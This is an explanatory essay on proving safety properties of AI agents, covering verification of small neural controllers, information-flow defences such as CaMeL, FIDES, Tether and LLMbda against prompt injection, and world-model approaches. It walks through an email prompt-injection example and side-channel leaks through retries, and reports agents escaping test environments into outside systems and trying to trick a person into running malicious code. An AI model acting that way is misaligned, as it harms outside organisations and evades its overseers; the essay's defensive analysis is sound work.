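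The information a model provider gives a system developer resembles a contract between components, but it is much weaker than the contracts for the braking car. A description of a model's limitations doesn't guarantee any output for any set of inputs, so a developer can't derive an agent's safety from it. Intended purpose is also an awkward basis for rules about agents, since a company may sell the same agent for answering email, writing software and making purchases.

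## What can be proved about an agent and its environment?

We can verify an agent together with its surroundings instead of judging it by its language model. As with the braking car, this requires a state, a function f that gives the next state, and a set of states to avoid. For an agent that works in a shell (a program that runs typed commands), the state includes every file and running program on the machine. If the agent also uses a browser, f has to predict what any website will return. The states to avoid are also difficult to specify, because nobody can write down "do nothing the user would object to" as a set of states.

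### Agents small enough to verify completely

Researchers at Imperial College London have studied systems where all three exist. Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, define such a system as an environment, a network that chooses actions, and a set of starting states. They translate the whole loop into linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables, and a standard optimisation program then searches for a run that ends in a forbidden state. For a ReLU neuron with input x between l and u and output y, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, use the constraints

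y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ x − l(1 − δ),

where δ is 0 or 1. If δ is 1, they force y = x, and if δ is 0, they force y = 0. Each further step of the loop needs another copy of the constraints for the network and the environment. The encoding of the network is exact, so the method doesn't suffer from the growing over-approximations of reachability tools, but it gets slow quickly.

The 2018 test case was a network that balances a pendulum. The solver found a state in which the pendulum is falling to the left and the network pushes it further left. It also showed that no mirror-image state exists on the right, so the network treats the two sides differently. Checks that covered eight steps took up to 150 s. The pendulum's equations contain sines, which linear constraints can't express, so the researchers trained small networks to imitate them. Their results hold for the imitation but may not hold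 for the exact equations.

In their 2020 work, Akintunde and colleagues allowed the environment to respond in several ways. They used the same VerticalCAS encounter as ARCH-COMP but checked every sequence of the pilot's choices, whereas the contest's tools fixed one rule for the pilot. When the aircraft starts by descending at 19.5 ft/s, all 729 sequences over the first six of the benchmark's ten seconds keep it more than 100 ft from the intruder. The check for the sixth second alone took 13 minutes, and the number of sequences triples with each further second.

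In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) extended the approach to networks with memory and to several agents at once. In about 10 s, they proved that a network with two layers of 16 neurons keeps a pole balanced on a cart forever. They did this by finding an invariant, but the cart starts in the centre with the pole upright, which makes the problem much easier than the ARCH-COMP version. With up to four agents, each with two layers of eight neurons, they checked properties covering up to nine time steps, and the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

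A language-model agent is far outside this range, and faster solvers will not bring it within range. The pilot has three choices per second, while a web page of 1,000 characters from a 100-character alphabet has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible contents. The agent's network also has billions of parameters instead of a few hundred neurons.

### Letting the model and the web do anything

A proof is still possible if it doesn't depend on what the model outputs or what a website returns. Guards for physical systems work this way, and the same approach applies to data. The software around the model labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it, and uses only these labels to determine whether to allow an action. The state is the list of labels, f is the rule for updating them, and the states to avoid are those in which data has reached someone who may not read it. Engineers can write down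 all three even for an open environment, because none of them depends on what a page or a reply contains.

Such systems mainly address prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in text it was only supposed to read. Two well-known defences are Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Both build on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use two language models. One plans and calls tools but doesn't normally see untrusted text, and the other reads that text but has no tools.

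Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three recent emails and send the summary to the user's manager. One of the emails is from a stranger and tells the agent to send the user's mail to a new address. With FIDES, the task can run as follows:

1. The software labels the user's request as trusted and the text of the emails as untrusted.
2. The planning model calls the tool that reads emails. The software stores their text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
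3. The planning model asks the second model to summarise the variable. The second model may fall for the stranger's instruction, but it can only write text, and the software labels that text as untrusted.
4. The planning model asks to send the summary to the manager. The manager's address comes from the user's request, so the software allows the call even though the message is untrusted.

The planning model can also open the variable and read the emails itself. From then on, the software treats everything the model requests as untrusted, so an attempt to write to the stranger's address fails the check. The guarantee resembles the one for the car's guard. With u for any action the model might request, it is

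for every u, if u sends a message and the software carries it out, the recipient's address is trusted.

This holds even for a model that an attacker controls.

A second rule protects confidentiality. If Ann, Ben and Cem may read one document, and Ben, Cem and Dana may read another, then text based on both may go only to Ben and Cem. With this rule switched on, the agent in the example could send the summary only if the manager was allowed to read all three emails.

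Neither rule ensures that the summary is correct. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could tell the second model to write an empty summary. A stricter rule could also require the message text to be trusted, but then the agent could never send a summary of an untrusted email.

### The price in completed tasks

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated workplaces and 36 attacker goals. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without checks, and none succeeded against one with them. The second count includes only attacks that broke the rules, so Costa and colleagues left out a few others, such as those that changed some text without changing what the agent did.

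| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

*Share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody attacked it, from Costa and colleagues.*

Better models reduce the loss in completed tasks. With OpenAI's o1, which handled variables more reliably, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and o1 is now an old model. But some of the loss will remain with any model, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and a system that checks only labels can't distinguish this from prompt injection.

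Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks while "maintaining comparable task performance". But in *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its performance on the banking tasks. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL and their own extension of it on all 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. CaMeL completed 49. Both systems failed 22 tasks because the model's plan was wrong, which a stronger model could fix, but both also blocked 17 legitimate tasks.

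In one of their examples, an agent reads a chat channel, finds Bob's email address there, and writes to Bob about a meeting at 3 pm. Because the address comes from untrusted text, the check fails even if the user wanted the email sent. Any rule that stops the agent from writing to a stranger's new address will also block this email, unless the user approves the address. But people who have to approve many requests tend to stop reading them.

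### Information that leaks without being copied

FIDES guarantees that the agent never copies secret data to a place where outsiders can read it. The guarantee doesn't cover what outsiders can infer from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent sends a thank-you note only to customers with more than £10,000 in their accounts. The note contains no secret, but anyone who sees it arrive and knows the rule learns that the customer has more than £10,000. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean banning almost every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything secret.

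They also describe a deliberate exception in which the planning model may receive the answer to a yes-or-no question about untrusted text, such as whether any email contains a meeting request. A stranger then controls one bit of the planning model's input. Ten such questions would let an attacker choose among 1,024 combinations of answers, which is still far less dangerous than free text.

CaMeL tries to track information that leaks through decisions, but Garby and colleagues found two gaps. A variable that a program leaves unchanged can reveal which branch the program took, and CaMeL misses this. CaMeL also doesn't track information that passes through the loop that reruns it after a failure. Whether it blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and twenty attempts are enough to identify one number out of a million.

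LLMbda is a small programming language for agents. Its developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that secrets can't influence what outsiders see, except by affecting whether a program finishes. The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that the model writes during the task, as long as the program doesn't use an explicit command to relabel data. A second theorem limits what that command can affect. The software that calls the model is the same code that the theorems describe, so nobody has to check that an implementation matches the proof. The LLMbda agent completed about as many of the banking tasks as CaMeL did without its own checks.

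Attacks still succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. This doesn't necessarily contradict the theorems, which guarantee that the software tracks labels correctly, but not that the people who chose the labels and rules excluded every harmful action.

### Shell commands, plans and permissions

FIDES and CaMeL rely on tools with clearly named inputs, such as a recipient and a message. A shell command has no such structure, since it can start a script that reads, writes and uploads almost anything. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) handles this by running each command on a disposable copy of the file system. It records which files the command uses and holds back its network requests. It makes the changes permanent and releases the requests only if the policy allows everything the command did.

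In their example, a company's inventory is secret and a status report is public. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory over it, and then tries to upload it again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows only the first, because copying the inventory marked the report secret too. If a script reads one file and later writes another, Tether treats this as a data flow from the first to the second. This over-approximation can block a harmless script, but it avoids missing flows between files that Tether tracks.

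The researchers applied one policy to 344 attacks and 1,590 harmless runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether stopped every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. Its scope excludes actions that go through background programs or databases, where Tether can only block access completely. It also excludes attacks that break no rule about data, such as writing a subtle flaw into a program the agent may edit.

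The Lean proofs cover Tether's policy. They assume that the operating system works and that Tether interprets the recorded activity correctly. The researchers tested the second assumption with automatically generated inputs but did not prove it.

Some rules apply to a whole task, such as requiring an agent to eventually resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. Blocking individual actions can't enforce this rule, because an agent can take only permitted actions and still never resolve or escalate the ticket. CaMeLoT therefore checks the plan before the agent starts. The planning model writes the plan as a short program, and CaMeLoT turns it into a finite set of states and checks every path through them. If a path breaks a rule, the model receives a description of the path and tries to repair the plan. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans, each of which broke a different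 rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They expected this result because they had deliberately chosen mostly rules that CaMeL can't naturally express. Verifying a plan shows that the agent will call the tool named "resolve", but it doesn't show that the incident will be over.

Planning in advance is harder when the agent operates a computer through its screen, because the next click depends on what appears. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planning model writes all the branches of the plan beforehand, and a separate model then looks at the screen and answers questions about it. A manipulated page could still steer the agent into the wrong branch, but it can't add a new one.

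If an agent remembers earlier tasks, an attacker's text can stay in its memory and take effect later. *PerMIT* (2026) gives machine-checked theorems about such a memory. They hold for any model, any attacker and any number of steps, provided that people meet the paper's stated conditions for setting up and using the system.

Widening an agent's permissions can also break tasks that used to work. Suppose an agent has two single-use permissions, one to email the accountant and one to email the manager, and the software uses up the first one on its list that fits. An administrator widens the accountant permission, which is listed first, to cover anybody. An email to the manager now uses up that permission, and a later email to the accountant fails because only the manager permission is left. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) therefore treats "the agent does nothing forbidden" and "tasks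 that used to work still work" as separate properties, and uses Lean to check whether changes to the permissions preserve the second.

### Proving an agent safe in a model of the world

Rules about data can't express a requirement like "nobody gets hurt". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a more ambitious approach with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states what must hold, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work in this direction through its Safeguarded AI programme.

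This is closed-loop verification with a much larger f. For an AI system that controls a city's water pumps, the world model could contain the pumps, the pipes and the demand for water, and engineers already have good equations for most of these. The specification could limit the pressure, and the guarantee could be that the probability of exceeding the limit in a year is below one in a million.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that the world model "need not be a 'complete' model of the world", because the detail it needs depends on the specification and on how people will use the system. The model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and should over-approximate those effects where feasible. This is a reply to the usual objection that nobody can build a complete model, and that a single missing mechanism can make the guarantee worthless.

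That is a good answer for the water pumps, but it is less convincing for an agent with a browser, because somebody has to know in advance which effects are relevant. Over-approximation doesn't solve this problem. If the world model allows strangers and websites to do anything, we can prove hardly any claim about harm, just as no warning distance was enough for a driver who might press any pedal. The claims we can still prove are mostly about the agent's own actions, and label tracking can already prove many of those with a far simpler model.

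An agent could also learn its world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for agents that build models in a form verifiers can analyze, and correct them when the environment deviates from them. This would help in environments that change slowly. But the agent discovers a deviation only after it happens, which is too late if the first one causes harm. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that accurate predictions alone don't make such a model safe, because errors in observation, memory or planning can also lead to unsafe decisions.

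### When the boundary is in the wrong place

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. A Russian trade report, Открытые системы's *Еврокомиссия расследует «побеги» ИИ-агентов OpenAI и Anthropic из тестовых сред* (2026), describes how an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and how an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations.

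People who test an agent assume that its actions have no effect outside the test environment. A world model built on that assumption would not have included Hugging Face. A verifier could then have proved that the agent never harms an outside system, and the proof would have been correct within the model. Over-approximating the behaviour of everything inside the test environment would not have helped, because the model was missing what lay outside it.

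Tracking labels doesn't remove this assumption. Sistla and colleagues say Tether's guarantees don't cover escapes from the sandbox, the isolated area where commands run. The assumption is also riskier for an agent than for a car, because fog makes a sensor break its contract by chance, while a capable agent can search for a way around the proof's assumptions. Developers can reduce the risk by making the boundary simple enough to verify, for example by physically disconnecting the test machines, but an agent that needs the web for its task can't work on a disconnected machine.

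The incidents have become an early test of the EU's AI Act, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October. According to Открытые системы, the EU's AI Office found the companies' first documents insufficient and asked for details of their safety procedures, external evaluations and monitoring, none of which is a proof about the model or its environment. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, and some argue that its research exemption covers such tests. In early December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

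### Which properties need testing and monitoring

Whether a proof is possible depends mainly on whether software can recognise a violation from labels and recorded actions, without judging what a text means or what people will do with it.

| Statement about an agent | Proof for any model? | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| It never copies secret data to an outsider | yes | correct labels, and software that sees every way out |
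| It disconnects a computer only after approval | yes | an approval step that the agent can't fake |
| It closes or escalates every ticket it opens | only for a fixed plan | tools that do what their names suggest |
| Its summary of an email is accurate | no | tests, and people who check samples |
| It doesn't deliberately do permitted work badly | no | tests, and monitoring in use |
| Nobody outside the company comes to harm | no | all of the above, and limits on what the agent can reach |

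Testing has already found behaviour that rules about data would miss. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute observed agents from both companies taking unauthorised actions, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code. A permission system can stop an agent from running such code itself. But if the agent may write to its user, it can ask the user to run the code, and rules about data would allow the message because the user is a permitted recipient and the message need not contain any secret data. A person or another AI system has to read the message and judge whether the request is honest, and only testing can show how often they misjudge it.
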